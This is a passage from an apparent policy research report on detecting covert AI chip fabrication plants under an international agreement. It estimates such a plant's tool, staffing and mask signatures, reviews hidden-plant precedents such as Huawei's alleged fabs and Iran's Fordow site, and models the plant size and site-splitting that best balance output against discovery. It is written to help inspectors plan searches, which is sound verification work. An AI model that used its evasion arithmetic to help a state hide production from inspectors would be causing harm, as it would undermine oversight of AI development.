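A plant's tools are harder to hide in the statistics. At the earlier estimate of $17–28 million per tool, the 100 wspm plant's 110 tools cost $1.9–3.1 billion and the 1,000 wspm plant's 150 cost $2.6–4.2 billion. The most revealing purchase is the immersion scanner. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan make them for general sale, and ASML sells somewhat more than 100 a year. The two smaller plants need one each, and the largest needs perhaps five. One scanner is a small share of the market, but it has a serial number, arrives in many crates and takes the maker's engineers weeks to install.

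Servicing the machines produces records for years. Scanners need replacement laser parts, pumps need rebuilding and etching chambers wear out. Some of this maintenance depends on how many wafers the plant processes, but much of it depends on time. A toolmaker that knows where each machine is and who orders its parts can notice when a machine has moved or when parts go to an address with no registered machine.

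A plant needs about 80 masks for one chip design whatever its size, which makes masks the clearest case of a fixed signature. The largest plant might want several copies so that its scanners could print the same layer at once, and every correction to the design means replacing some of the set. Anyone who handles a full set can see it is for a large, advanced processor with many repeated cores, so mask shops are one of the few places where an outsider could learn what the plant makes as well as how much it buys.

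### The people who know

No published figure gives the smallest workforce that could run a complete 7 nm-class line, so the fixed part of the workforce here is a guess based on the jobs involved. Suppose the plant employs two engineers for each of 105 kinds of tool, which makes 210. If each technician on duty looks after three kinds of tool, the plant needs 35 technicians at any time. Filling each of those posts around the clock takes about five people, or 175 in total. Another 65 could look after water, gas, power and safety, bringing the fixed part to 450. Adding TSMC's 0.15 people per wspm gives 600 at 1,000 wspm. NY Creates has a larger staff for a line of similar capacity, which suggests that 600 isn't too high.

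Far more people would know something. Builders, delivery drivers and suppliers' engineers would visit the site, and staff would leave and take their knowledge with them. Many wouldn't know the plant broke an agreement, and some wouldn't know it made AI chips, but everyone who worked in the cleanroom would know it was a chip plant.

The table gives each signature at the three sizes. Where the text estimates a value in two ways, the table shows both ends of the range.

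| Signature | Fixed part | Added by each 1,000 wspm | 100 wspm | 1,000 wspm | 5,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 105 | 45 | 110 | 150 | 330 |
| Cleanroom (m²) | 1,800–4,500 | 770–1,900 | 1,900–4,700 | 2,600–6,500 | 5,600–14,000 |
| Electricity (MW) | 4.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Water (m³ a day) | 0–430 | 180–210 | 20–450 | 200–620 | 1,000–1,400 |
| Nitrogen (m³ an hour) | 1,050 | 450 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,300 |
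| Resist (litres a month) | almost none | 160 | 16 | 160 | 800 |
| Blank wafers (a year) | almost none | 12,000 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Masks for one design | 80 | none, apart from copies | 80 | 80 | 80 or more |
| Staff | 450 | 150 | 465 | 600 | 1,200 |

The wafer, water and electricity rates are the most reliable figures because they come from a real company's totals, although those totals cover a mix of processes. The fixed parts are estimated from tool counts, and the staff figure is the least reliable.

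A plant running at 100 wspm reveals almost as much as one running at 1,000. It needs about three-quarters of the tools, electricity and staff but makes only a tenth of the chips. Either plant's use of electricity, water and nitrogen could pass for that of a data centre or an ordinary factory. Inspectors can learn much more from the tools, masks and people, whose numbers fall little when output is cut.

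These figures are for a plant that makes only processor dies. If the 1,000 wspm plant also had to supply its own HBM, it would need about 5,400 wspm of memory production at Chinese yields. By the same formulas, the memory plant would need about 350 tools, 15 MW and 1,260 staff. Each figure is more than twice the processor plant's, so the memory plant would be easier to detect.

### How inspectors would look for it

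Monitoring what suppliers sell looks the most promising of the methods Baker lists for finding undeclared fabs, because the number of tools falls much less than output as a fab gets smaller. His plan for catching undeclared machines at declared fabs adds video surveillance and perimeter monitoring at the most centralised suppliers, and the same records would help find a separate plant. Baker based the plan on methods that nuclear inspectors have used, and he presents it as an illustration, not a policy proposal. The evidence that such methods work comes from nuclear programmes, so it is a matter of judgement whether they would work as well for chip tools.

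*Verification methods for international AI agreements* relies more on remote sensing, energy data, customs records and banks. It says remote sensing could find chip plants by their visual and thermal signatures, but it explains this only for data centres, where thousands of processors give off heat. A chip plant also gives off heat, but at 1,000 wspm it gives off no more than the small data centres that are already hard to pick out.

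Its customs proposal is stronger. Governments would look for imports that declared facilities can't account for. The paper's precedent is Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks who receives exported defence equipment before and after delivery. Under the financial intelligence proposal, banks would report unusual purchases. Even the smallest plant would need at least $2 billion of tools, which is enough to attract attention, although a government can move money without a commercial bank questioning it.

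Scher and Thiergart are the most optimistic about detection. They judge a covert chip supply chain "very difficult" to build. They also rate intelligence work against unregistered chip plants as highly feasible within a year and suggest that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough, but give no data for either claim. They expect that tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners could probably prevent covert production for years, but a 7 nm-class plant doesn't need EUV. They also assume an opponent willing to spend billions on AI projects and perhaps billions more on evading verification, who could afford a $2–3 billion set of tools. "Very difficult" is still fair because building the plant would be hard even in the open, but that doesn't mean other states would find it.

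*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a whistleblower programme that could offer legal protection, secure channels and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, earned $83 million between them. This is a poor guide to a secret state project, because the US government was protecting people who reported a company, whereas a government that was itself breaking the rules could arrest people who reported it. The paper acknowledges that a state might cut its employees off from inspectors, and suggests regular in-person interviews as one remedy.

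*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is based partly on 18 expert interviews, treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and calls the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well people lie. The paper classes satellite images as a less robust supplement. It covers the use of AI chips, not their manufacture, but the point about accomplices applies directly to a fab, where even 100 wspm takes hundreds of people.

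Harack, Trager and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that where the stakes are high, a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people it trusts. They disagree most sharply with Scher and Thiergart about tracking experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or fabrication, and rate tracking them as highly feasible within a year. Harack and colleagues think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible and would cause serious strategic problems.

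Harack and colleagues are probably closer to the truth about chip plants. TSMC's first Arizona phase alone employs about 3,000 people, so the number worldwide who know how to run part of an advanced fab must be far above the thousands. Inspectors could still track the smaller group who have brought a whole process into production, and ask questions if several of them left a declared fab in the same year without an obvious new employer.

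Harack and colleagues also explain that no search can settle whether a state has a secret plant, because a state can hardly prove that it has no plants beyond the ones it reveals. Their partial answer is that a state has limited money and skilled people, so the more it commits to known production, the less it has left for secret production.

That argument works better for people and tools than for chips, because a plant needs a certain number of staff and tools however little it makes. Suppose a state has 60,000 wspm of declared advanced capacity, which is SemiAnalysis' estimate for SMIC in 2026. At the ratios used here, that takes about 9,000 staff and 3,000 tools. A secret 1,000 wspm plant would add only 1.7 percent to the state's wafer capacity, but 5 percent to its tools and nearly 7 percent to its staff. A secret 100 wspm plant would add less than 0.2 percent to capacity, but 4 percent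 to tools and 5 percent to staff. Inspectors who could account for tools to within 2 or 3 percent would have a reasonable chance of noticing either plant, but an equally accurate count of wafers would miss both.

### A state with its own toolmakers

Most of this evidence depends on sales records, but a state that makes its own chipmaking tools leaves no export licences, customs entries or foreign invoices. It can also service the tools without visitors from abroad. This is a serious objection because it removes much of the evidence that shrinks least as a plant gets smaller.

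The usual reply is that a state that makes its own tools has more plants and people to keep secret. Each kind of tool needs its own designers, assembly hall and suppliers of parts such as pumps, valves, lenses and lasers. If 20 domestic companies supplied the plant and 30 people at each knew that some deliveries went to an undeclared site, another 600 people would know about it, as many as work in the 1,000 wspm plant itself. Foreign intelligence services would also have 20 more organisations in which to find a source.

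The reply is only partly right, because the toolmakers needn't be secret. They would already supply declared fabs, and most of their employees could build and ship machines without knowing where a few of the machines went. The state would have to hide the difference between the number of tools its companies made and the number its declared fabs received. An inspector with access to the toolmakers' serial numbers, parts orders and test records could look for that difference. Without such access, other states would depend on spies, intercepted messages and people willing to talk.

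If McGuire is right about the limits of Chinese tools, the objection doesn't yet fully apply to any 7 nm-class plant. But an agreement that registered only foreign sales would lose its best evidence as Chinese toolmakers caught up. It would therefore need to count domestically made tools from the start, while declared fabs still depend on foreign scanners.

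## Hidden and disguised chip plants on record

No agreement on AI chips exists yet, so there is no case of a secret fab breaking one. The closest cases are Chinese plants and machines built under US export controls, and an Iranian uranium plant that broke nuclear rules. The builders hid different things depending on the rules they faced. US controls apply mainly to listed companies and sites, so Chinese firms allegedly disguised who ran a plant or what its tools were for. Iran hid the plant itself, because nuclear safeguards apply to every enrichment plant in a country.

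### The fabs attributed to Huawei

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, claimed that Huawei was secretly building chip plants across China. The claim came from a presentation to SIA members that reached Bloomberg, according to *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (2023). TRT World reported that the SIA said Huawei had moved into chipmaking in 2022, acquired at least two plants and started building three more, with an estimated $30 billion from the state. If the plants were in other companies' names, Huawei might be able to buy American tools through them.

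The three Shenzhen plants in the *Financial Times* satellite images are in the Guanlan district. Construction began there in plain view in 2022, but the newspaper didn't link the plants to Huawei until 2025. Its sources said Huawei ran one of them to make 7 nm phone and Ascend processors, OODA Loop reports. The other two belonged to SwaySure, a memory maker, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of a Huawei laboratory, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025).

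It was harder to tell whether the Huawei plant was running. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* took the newspaper's report to mean that it was, but TrendForce's summary of the same report says the plant was at least a year from full operation, partly because it would rely on untested Chinese tools. TrendForce is probably right, since a later *Financial Times* report, summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), said a plant for Huawei's AI chips was expected to start production at the end of 2025 and two more in 2026.

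In July 2026, the TechRadar article *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* repeated a claim that Huawei controls at least 11 fabs. Tsai and Li had given that number in May 2025 in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, citing Korean media and unnamed industry insiders. Their details don't fit together well. They count nine fabs at three of the seven companies and three more at SwaySure, which already makes twelve. They also report that at least five of the 11 can make chips below 7 nm, and the companies with those fabs include a memory maker and a specialist in simple chips for connected devices. That is hard to believe when China's leading chipmaker is still at about 7 nm.

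The newer claims about SwaySure are no better supported. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* quotes the technology site XDA Developers, which found no independent confirmation and traced many of the technical details to a single account on X. Huawei denies running the network, and in 2025 it denied planning a fab of its own. Those denials could be literally true if city governments own the plants and Huawei only directs them.

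Official records give better evidence of a link. China's company registry lists a Shenzhen city investment fund as SiCarrier's sole owner, and the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases, as Sinocities points out. TechRadar considers the US listings the strongest corroboration. The listings show what American officials believe, but the officials may not have seen better evidence than the journalists.

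All these plants are far larger than the secret fab considered here. The *Financial Times* report of August 2025 said the three plants for Huawei could together exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines, which SemiAnalysis put at 45,000 wspm for the end of that year. *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* gives SwaySure's memory plant a planned capacity of 140,000 wspm, also unconfirmed. A state can evidently keep outsiders arguing for years over who runs a huge plant, but these cases provide little evidence about whether it could hide a small one.

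People could similarly disagree about what research sites are for. Tsai and Li count ten in the network, some so large that analysts suspect they also make chips in limited volume.

### Two buildings, one cleanroom

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes a disguise that needs no secret building. SMIC has two neighbouring fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The fabs operate as one continuous cleanroom, but US rules treat them as separate. One makes advanced processors, so it is on the Entity List, which restricts American sales to named companies and sites. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import many tools that its neighbour can't.

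The bridge shows that SMIC could use those tools for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues plausibly infer that it does, but they don't document what crosses the bridge. An inspector inside the plant could find out by following a few boxes of wafers or reading the track's records, which an export official in Washington can't do.

PXW, which was on the Entity List, also had a neighbour that could have bought tools for it. Pengjin, a chip company not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street. Tools can also go to a warehouse first and into a restricted fab later. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A complete set of tools for a 1,000 wspm plant, at $2.6–4.2 billion, would have cost between a third and three-fifths of that. Suppliers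 knew about the sales, but it was uncertain where the machines ended up, which is a good reason for an agreement to track each machine as well as each buyer.

Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume they can't control how a tool is used once it is in the country. That makes sense for export controls, but it would be too pessimistic for an agreement that let inspectors into the fabs.

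A change in how dimensions are calculated can also disguise a chip process. The American controls of 2022 covered memory made with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines) of 18 nm or less, which included CXMT's process. In 2023 a new method of calculating half-pitch put the same process just outside the limit, and CXMT renamed the process 19 nm. The 28 nm threshold in the If Anyone Builds It draft could have the same problem unless the annex specified dimensions that inspectors could measure.

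### The Shenzhen prototype

The Chinese case with the strictest secrecy is a prototype EUV scanner built in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team had finished the machine in early 2025 and that it filled nearly an entire factory floor. At the time of the report, it had produced EUV light but not a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

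China was open about its ambitions but kept the machine and the people building it secret. Former ASML engineers worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. Huawei kept its semiconductor teams apart, and some employees slept on site during the week with limited access to their phones. The wider effort involved thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country.

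Reuters got the story mainly from people with knowledge of the project, two of whom supplied most of the central claims. It couldn't show the machine, but it found supporting public evidence. A former head of light-source technology at ASML was leading a Chinese team that had filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. A state optics institute was advertising uncapped pay for lithography researchers, and Chinese auctions were selling old ASML equipment. This kind of evidence shows that a country is working on EUV, but not where. The article appeared less than a year after the machine was finished, but about six years into the government's programme.

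China's prototype scanner is only one of about a hundred kinds of tool that a 7 nm-class plant needs, and it can't yet pattern chips. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but customers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. China can move faster because it has an example to copy. But its prototype is many times larger than ASML's scanner, which is about the size of a school bus, so it would be an odd choice for a small plant.

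News from 2026 has changed little. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed in October that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype light source that falls far short of commercial needs. Experts doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, said that state-backed projects face pressure to show results and that publicity helps them attract money. A secret fab's managers might feel some of the same pressure to show results, though only to their own government.

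China's progress on older lithography matters more for a small 7 nm-class plant. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, named Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion scanners. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The company had existed since August 2023 without a website or any public account of its work. A source identified it nearly three years later, and corporate and recruitment records showed it shared an address with a lithography start-up linked to SiCarrier.

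One good immersion scanner is enough for about 1,000 wafer starts per month. Aishengna's scanners still need testing and are far behind ASML's. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that he had yet to hear of an earlier Chinese DUV machine in mass production. But if Aishengna's scanners work, a secret Chinese fab could avoid buying a scanner from abroad, which would be its most revealing foreign purchase.

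### Fordow

Iran's Fordow plant, about 20 km north of the city of Qom, is the closest precedent for a secret plant that was much smaller than the declared one but large enough for a military purpose. It was built to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. This is done with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders connected in groups called cascades.

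Daily Alert's *U.S. Background Briefing on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) quotes an American official who said in September 2009 that Fordow could hold about 3,000 centrifuges and that Iran had meant it to be secret from the start. That was about a third as many centrifuges as Iran already had at its declared plant at Natanz, where 3,936 were operating and 4,756 more were installed, according to an IAEA report that Daily Alert also quotes. Iran planned to make Natanz much larger. A later IAEA report (2011) describes plans for eight units of 18 cascades in one of Natanz's two halls, initially with 164 centrifuges in each cascade. That makes 8 × 18 × 164 = 23,616 centrifuges, nearly eight times Fordow's total.

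Construction of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant on 25 September 2009, and inspectors visited it on 26 and 27 October, as the IAEA (2009) reported. The public learned of it three to seven years after work began, depending on which start date is used. The plant was still unfinished, and Iran planned to start operating it in 2011.

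Foreign governments knew about the Iranian enrichment plant long before it was announced. On the day of the announcement, a State Department spokesman said the United States had been watching the site for several years, according to Iran Watch's *Remarks by Department Spokesperson Ian Kelley on Iranian Nuclear Facility (Excerpts)* (2009). He wouldn't discuss the intelligence, so the case doesn't show whether a satellite image, an intercepted message or an informant first revealed the plant. The site was on a military base, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, and the tunnels, guards or purchases could all have attracted attention.

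Analysts who knew Fordow's size still disagreed about what it was good for. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka argued that it suited neither a commercial programme nor a military one. In FAS's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, they estimated that each centrifuge produced 0.44 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year, or about 1,320 for the whole plant. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Brannan (2009) disputed that the plant was too small for weapons. They thought that argument rested mainly on an estimate that 3,000 centrifuges would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, which is hardly too long for a state that has none.

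Estimates of Fordow's output varied by a factor of four. American officials thought the plant could supply one or two bombs a year, while Iran Watch calculated in *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) that it would need two years for one bomb at the rate Iran's centrifuges were then achieving. A fab's output is similarly hard to estimate because its yield is uncertain, and plausible defect densities change the output about fourfold.

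### Where the comparison with chips fails

Unlike a fab, a centrifuge plant can shrink roughly in proportion to its output. Its cascades do much the same work, so a plant with an eighth of the output needs roughly an eighth of the centrifuges. If fabs scaled the same way, a 1,000 wspm plant would need about 45 tools instead of 150. Anyone who generalises from Fordow will therefore overestimate how much a state can reduce a fab's traces by building small.

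Chip fabs also differ from uranium enrichment plants in what they produce. One bomb's worth of enriched uranium can change a state's military position, and the state can store it without running any equipment. A useful stock of AI chips numbers in the thousands, so a fab has to keep running to build it up, and the chips then need a lot of electricity.

Detection could be harder for chips, though. By 2009, inspectors were already visiting Natanz and foreign intelligence services had been following Iran's programme for years. Nobody has comparable experience searching for undeclared fabs. There are also hundreds of ordinary chip plants, far more than there are ordinary enrichment plants, so a search would produce many more innocent candidates.

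The comparison does hold for what a state starts with. Iran already had thousands of centrifuges at Natanz, so it could copy a working design, and China could do the same with its 7 nm-class process.

### The plants missing from the list

The table gives the time between the start of each project and its public disclosure, except where noted.

| Case | What the builders hid, or allegedly hid | Size | Time until public | How it came out |
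|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's alleged fabs | Who runs them | Tens of thousands of wspm | About 1 year for the network, 3 for Guanlan | Trade group's presentation; insiders, site visits and satellite images |
| SMIC's linked buildings | Use of imported tools | Two commercial fabs | Unknown | Industry analysts |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | The machine and its builders | One machine on nearly a whole factory floor | Under 1 year after completion | Insiders, with some public records |
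| Aishengna | What the company made | About five scanners planned for 2026 | Nearly 3 years | An insider and company records |
| Fordow | The plant and its purpose | About 3,000 centrifuges | 3–7 years | Three governments, using undisclosed intelligence |

It would be easy to conclude that secret projects come to light within a few years, but a list like this can contain only the ones that did. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose several states each started a secret plant *t* years ago, and other states are equally likely to find any of them in any month. If finding a plant takes *T* years on average, then

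share found so far = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

average time to discovery among those found = *T* − *t* ÷ (e^(*t*/*T*) − 1)

If plants are five years old and take an average of three years to find, other states would have found 81 percent of them, after an average of 1.8 years. If plants of the same age take an average of ten years to find, other states would have found only 39 percent, after an average of 2.3 years. The two records would look almost the same, although most of the plants in the second case would still be secret.

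The record is also biased toward large plants, because they are easier to notice. The table has no chip plant near 100 or 1,000 wspm. Secret plants of that size may not exist, since there has been no AI chip agreement to evade, or they may not have been found.

Dates of public disclosure can also make detection look slower than it was. The United States knew about Fordow for years before revealing it, and governments may know of other plants they haven't revealed. The list may also contain mistakes, since Huawei might not run every fab that analysts attribute to it.

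Finding one secret plant doesn't show how many others there are. Oelrich and Barzashka thought Fordow's awkward size might mean it was one of several planned sites. Iran told inspectors that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities in operation or under construction, according to the IAEA report quoted in The Washington Note's *IAEA Report on Qom Facility Out*. The agency wrote back to ask whether Iran had decided to build any.

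## Choosing a size: output against the risk of discovery

A bigger secret fab makes more chips each month, but other states will probably find it sooner. A very small plant would make too few chips to matter, and a very large one would be too conspicuous to last, so the size that gives the most chips on average is somewhere in between. Inspectors would like to know roughly what that size is so that they can plan their searches around it. A simple model can illustrate the trade-off, but it isn't a forecast. Its discovery rates are guesses, because nobody has a record of secret fabs from which to measure them.

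### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a plant of *W* thousand wspm takes τ years to build, and other states discover it at a yearly rate of

*h* = *h*₀ + *kW*

Here *h*₀ is the risk from things every plant needs whatever its size, such as masks and one tool of each kind, and *k* is the extra risk from each additional 1,000 wspm. A rate of 0.1 means about a 10 percent chance of discovery in any one year. The rate is the same before and after the plant opens. Discovery ends production immediately, but the owner keeps using the chips it already has.

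The chance that the plant opens undiscovered is e^(−*h*τ). It then runs for 1 ÷ *h* years on average and starts 12,000*W* wafers a year. Multiplying these together gives

expected wafers = 12,000 × *W* × e^(−*h*τ) ÷ *h*

At the best size, a slight change in *W* makes no difference to this total. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to *W* and setting the result to zero gives

1 ÷ *W* − *k*τ − *k* ÷ *h* = 0

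The first term is the gain from extra capacity. The second is the loss from a higher risk of discovery during construction, and the third is the loss from a shorter working life. Multiplying by *Wh* and replacing *h* − *kW* with *h*₀ gives

*k*τ*W*(*h*₀ + *kW*) = *h*₀

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is

best *W* = [−*h*₀ + √(*h*₀² + 4*h*₀ ÷ τ)] ÷ 2*k*

With *h*₀ = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and τ = 3, the best size is about 2,800 wspm. The table compares it with other sizes.

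| Size (wspm) | Yearly discovery rate | Chance of opening | Average years of production once open | Expected wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 73% | 9.5 | 8,300 |
| 500 | 0.125 | 69% | 8.0 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 64% | 6.7 | 51,000 |
| 2,800 | 0.24 | 49% | 4.2 | 68,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 | 35% | 2.9 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 17% | 1.7 | 33,000 |

At the earlier estimate of 69,000 H100e per 12,000 wafers, 68,000 wafers would make about 390,000 H100e. Plants of 500 and 10,000 wspm would each make about half as much, although one is twenty times the size of the other. Because the peak is broad, inspectors shouldn't design a search only for plants of about 2,800 wspm.

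The averages also hide a gamble. More than half of all 2,800 wspm plants would never make a chip, and a few would run for a decade. A state that needs a particular number of chips would care more about its chance of getting them than about the average. If it needs *Q* wafers, that chance is

e^(−*h*(τ + *Q* ÷ 12,000*W*))

and the size that makes it highest is

*W* = √(*h*₀*Q* ÷ 12,000*k*τ)

| Output needed | Best size (wspm) | Chance of reaching it |
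|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 310 | 67% |
| 100,000 H100e | 980 | 51% |
| 1 million H100e | 3,100 | 14% |

A hundredfold increase in the output target raises the best plant size only tenfold. If an agreement were strict enough for 10,000 H100e to matter, inspectors should therefore worry about plants of a few hundred wspm. But even a plant that needed to make almost nothing would have only a 74 percent chance of opening, because the fixed risk of discovery applies throughout construction.

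### How much depends on the guesses

Two rough checks suggest that the discovery rates are not absurd, though neither could rule out rates half or twice as high. Iran's Fordow plant became public three to seven years after work began, which would fit a yearly rate of 0.14 to 0.33 if one case were enough to go by. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that espionage had a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a secret project. In the model, the chance of discovery reaches 70 percent after eight years for a 1,000 wspm plant and after five years for a 2,800 wspm plant.

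The next table shows the best size and the expected output there when one assumption changes.

| Change | Best size (wspm) | Expected wafers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 68,000 |
| Both discovery rates halved | 4,300 | 204,000 |
| Both discovery rates doubled | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Five years to build instead of three | 2,000 | 44,000 |
| Discovery twice as likely during construction | 1,800 | 36,000 |
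| One year between discovery and closure | 3,600 | 88,000 |
| Output counts only for the first five years | 4,100 | 51,000 |
| Risk mostly fixed (*h*₀ = 0.14, *k* = 0.01) | 15,700 | 260,000 |
| Risk mostly from size (*h*₀ = 0.05, *k* = 0.1) | 1,100 | 51,000 |
| Plant makes its own HBM | 550 | 5,700 |

Doubling the discovery rates cuts expected output by almost three-quarters, because fewer plants open and those that do don't last as long. Better detection therefore helps inspectors more than it would if it only shortened a plant's working life.

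Three years is probably optimistic for a newcomer, judging by Rapidus's reported trouble with memory cells, though a state that copies a working 7 nm-class line might manage it. In the model, time spent on wafers that yield no working chips has the same effect as time spent on construction.

The risk of discovery probably changes over the plant's life. Construction may be the riskiest period, because tools must be delivered and installed, and that would favour a smaller plant. But former employees and orders for spare parts accumulate as the plant runs. If that makes discovery more likely over time, or if the state wants its chips within a few years, a larger plant does better because it makes more chips in its early years.

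The model assumes that discovery closes the plant at once, which is optimistic. The United States watched Fordow for several years before revealing it. Each year between discovery and closure raises expected output by almost 30 percent, exactly as much as finishing construction a year sooner. An agreement under which inspectors find plants quickly but closure takes another year would lose much of the benefit of early discovery.

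The best size depends most on how much of the risk is fixed and how much grows with capacity. In the base case, the fixed part equals the risk from 2,000 wspm of capacity. By the earlier estimates, a plant's fixed set of tools is as large as the set added by about 2,300 wspm of capacity, and its fixed staff is as large as the staff added by 3,000 wspm. With total risk at 1,000 wspm unchanged, the best size would be about 3,200 wspm if discovery depended only on tools, and about 3,900 wspm if it depended only on staff.

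If the most revealing signatures hardly grow with the size of the plant, as with masks, a small plant runs nearly the same risk of discovery as a large one but makes far fewer chips. A state that mainly fears an informer in a mask shop therefore has little reason to build a small plant. When *k* is zero, the model has no best size, and only money, staff and tools limit how large the plant can be.

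The HBM case assumes that the project needs 5,400 wspm of memory for each 1,000 wspm of processors, that both plants carry the same risk per wafer, and that discovery of either one ends the whole project. Expected output falls to a twelfth of the base case. This change helps inspectors more than any other in the table, which strengthens the argument for strict control of HBM. However, a state could still use slower memory instead.

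### When inspectors take the chips too

Finding the plant might also lead inspectors to the chips. If they seize every chip on the day they discover the plant, a chip made just before discovery is worth almost nothing to its owner. The useful measure is then the total number of chip-years of use before discovery, which is proportional to

*W* × e^(−*h*τ) ÷ *h*²

The extra *h* in the denominator gives discovery more weight, so the best size falls from 2,800 to about 1,300 wspm. A 2,800 wspm plant would make more chips than a 1,300 wspm plant but provide about a fifth less use.

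Seizure of all the chips is unlikely, since the owner could have spread them over many sites. Inspectors may also find the chips first, because they use so much power, and trace them back to the factory. The discovery rate would then rise with every batch of chips in use, an effect the model leaves out.

The model's expected output also includes no penalty for a failed attempt, though discovery could bring sanctions, bombing or the end of the agreement. A state that feared those more than it valued 390,000 H100e wouldn't build a plant of any size. The model therefore applies only to a state that has already decided to take the risk, and it can't be used to estimate how likely that decision is.

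### One plant or several

A state could divide 2,800 wspm among several sites, but each site would need its own fixed set of tools, staff and masks. The table uses the earlier estimates of the number of tools, the number of staff and the cost per tool.

| | One plant of 2,800 wspm | Two of 1,400 wspm | Four of 700 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 230 | 340 | 550 |
| Cost of tools | $4–6 billion | $6–9 billion | $9–15 billion |
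| Staff | 870 | 1,320 | 2,220 |
| Masks for one design | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Expected wafers if each discovery exposes one plant | 68,000 | 119,000 | 166,000 |
| Expected wafers if any discovery exposes all | 68,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |

Splitting production among several small plants looks very good if finding one doesn't help inspectors find the others. Each small plant lasts longer than a large one would, and the rest keep running after one closes. But if a single discovery exposes the whole network, the risks add up. Four plants then have a combined yearly discovery rate of 4 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.54, and most networks are discovered before any plant opens.

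The expected output of two plants falls linearly between those extremes as the discovery of one becomes more likely to expose the other. It equals the expected output of a single large plant when that probability is about 61 percent.

The true chance could easily be higher. Plants that run the same process would share a recipe, mask data, suppliers and some of the few engineers who know how to bring a whole line into production. A government could keep the sites' ordinary workers apart, but the people who get the process working would be much harder to separate, because they would have to move between sites or explain the same fixes to different teams. Each of four new plants would also have only a quarter of the wafers to learn from, so yields would probably improve more slowly.

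Several plants would also leave a larger gap in a national count of tools. In a state with 60,000 wspm of declared advanced capacity, one secret 2,800 wspm plant would add nearly 8 percent to the number of tools, while four smaller plants with the same combined capacity would add about 18 percent. A state might still choose several plants, but inspectors can make that less attractive by using the mask orders, service records and senior engineers of the first plant they find to trace any others.

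### Diverting chips that already exist

Before building anything, a state would probably consider hiding some of the chips it already has or buying more through front companies. In *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project considers a Chinese diversion effort that begins a year before a deal with the United States. It assumes that China runs the effort competently and that the United States carries out the scenario's policies competently.

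The supplement, as quoted by a commenter, estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". A project could therefore count as successful even if American officials strongly suspected it. The same commenter gave the median as 1.5 million H100e. One of the scenario's authors replied that this figure was before accounting for detection.

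The range fits the claim that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, if that claim describes a bad case. The missing 1.5 percent is close to the top of the range. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. If that was the stock when the deal began, the median of 1.5 million would be 0.75 percent, and governments would have tracked 99.25 percent. (The 1.5 million chips and the 1.5 percent are easy to confuse, but 1.5 percent of 200 million is 3 million.)

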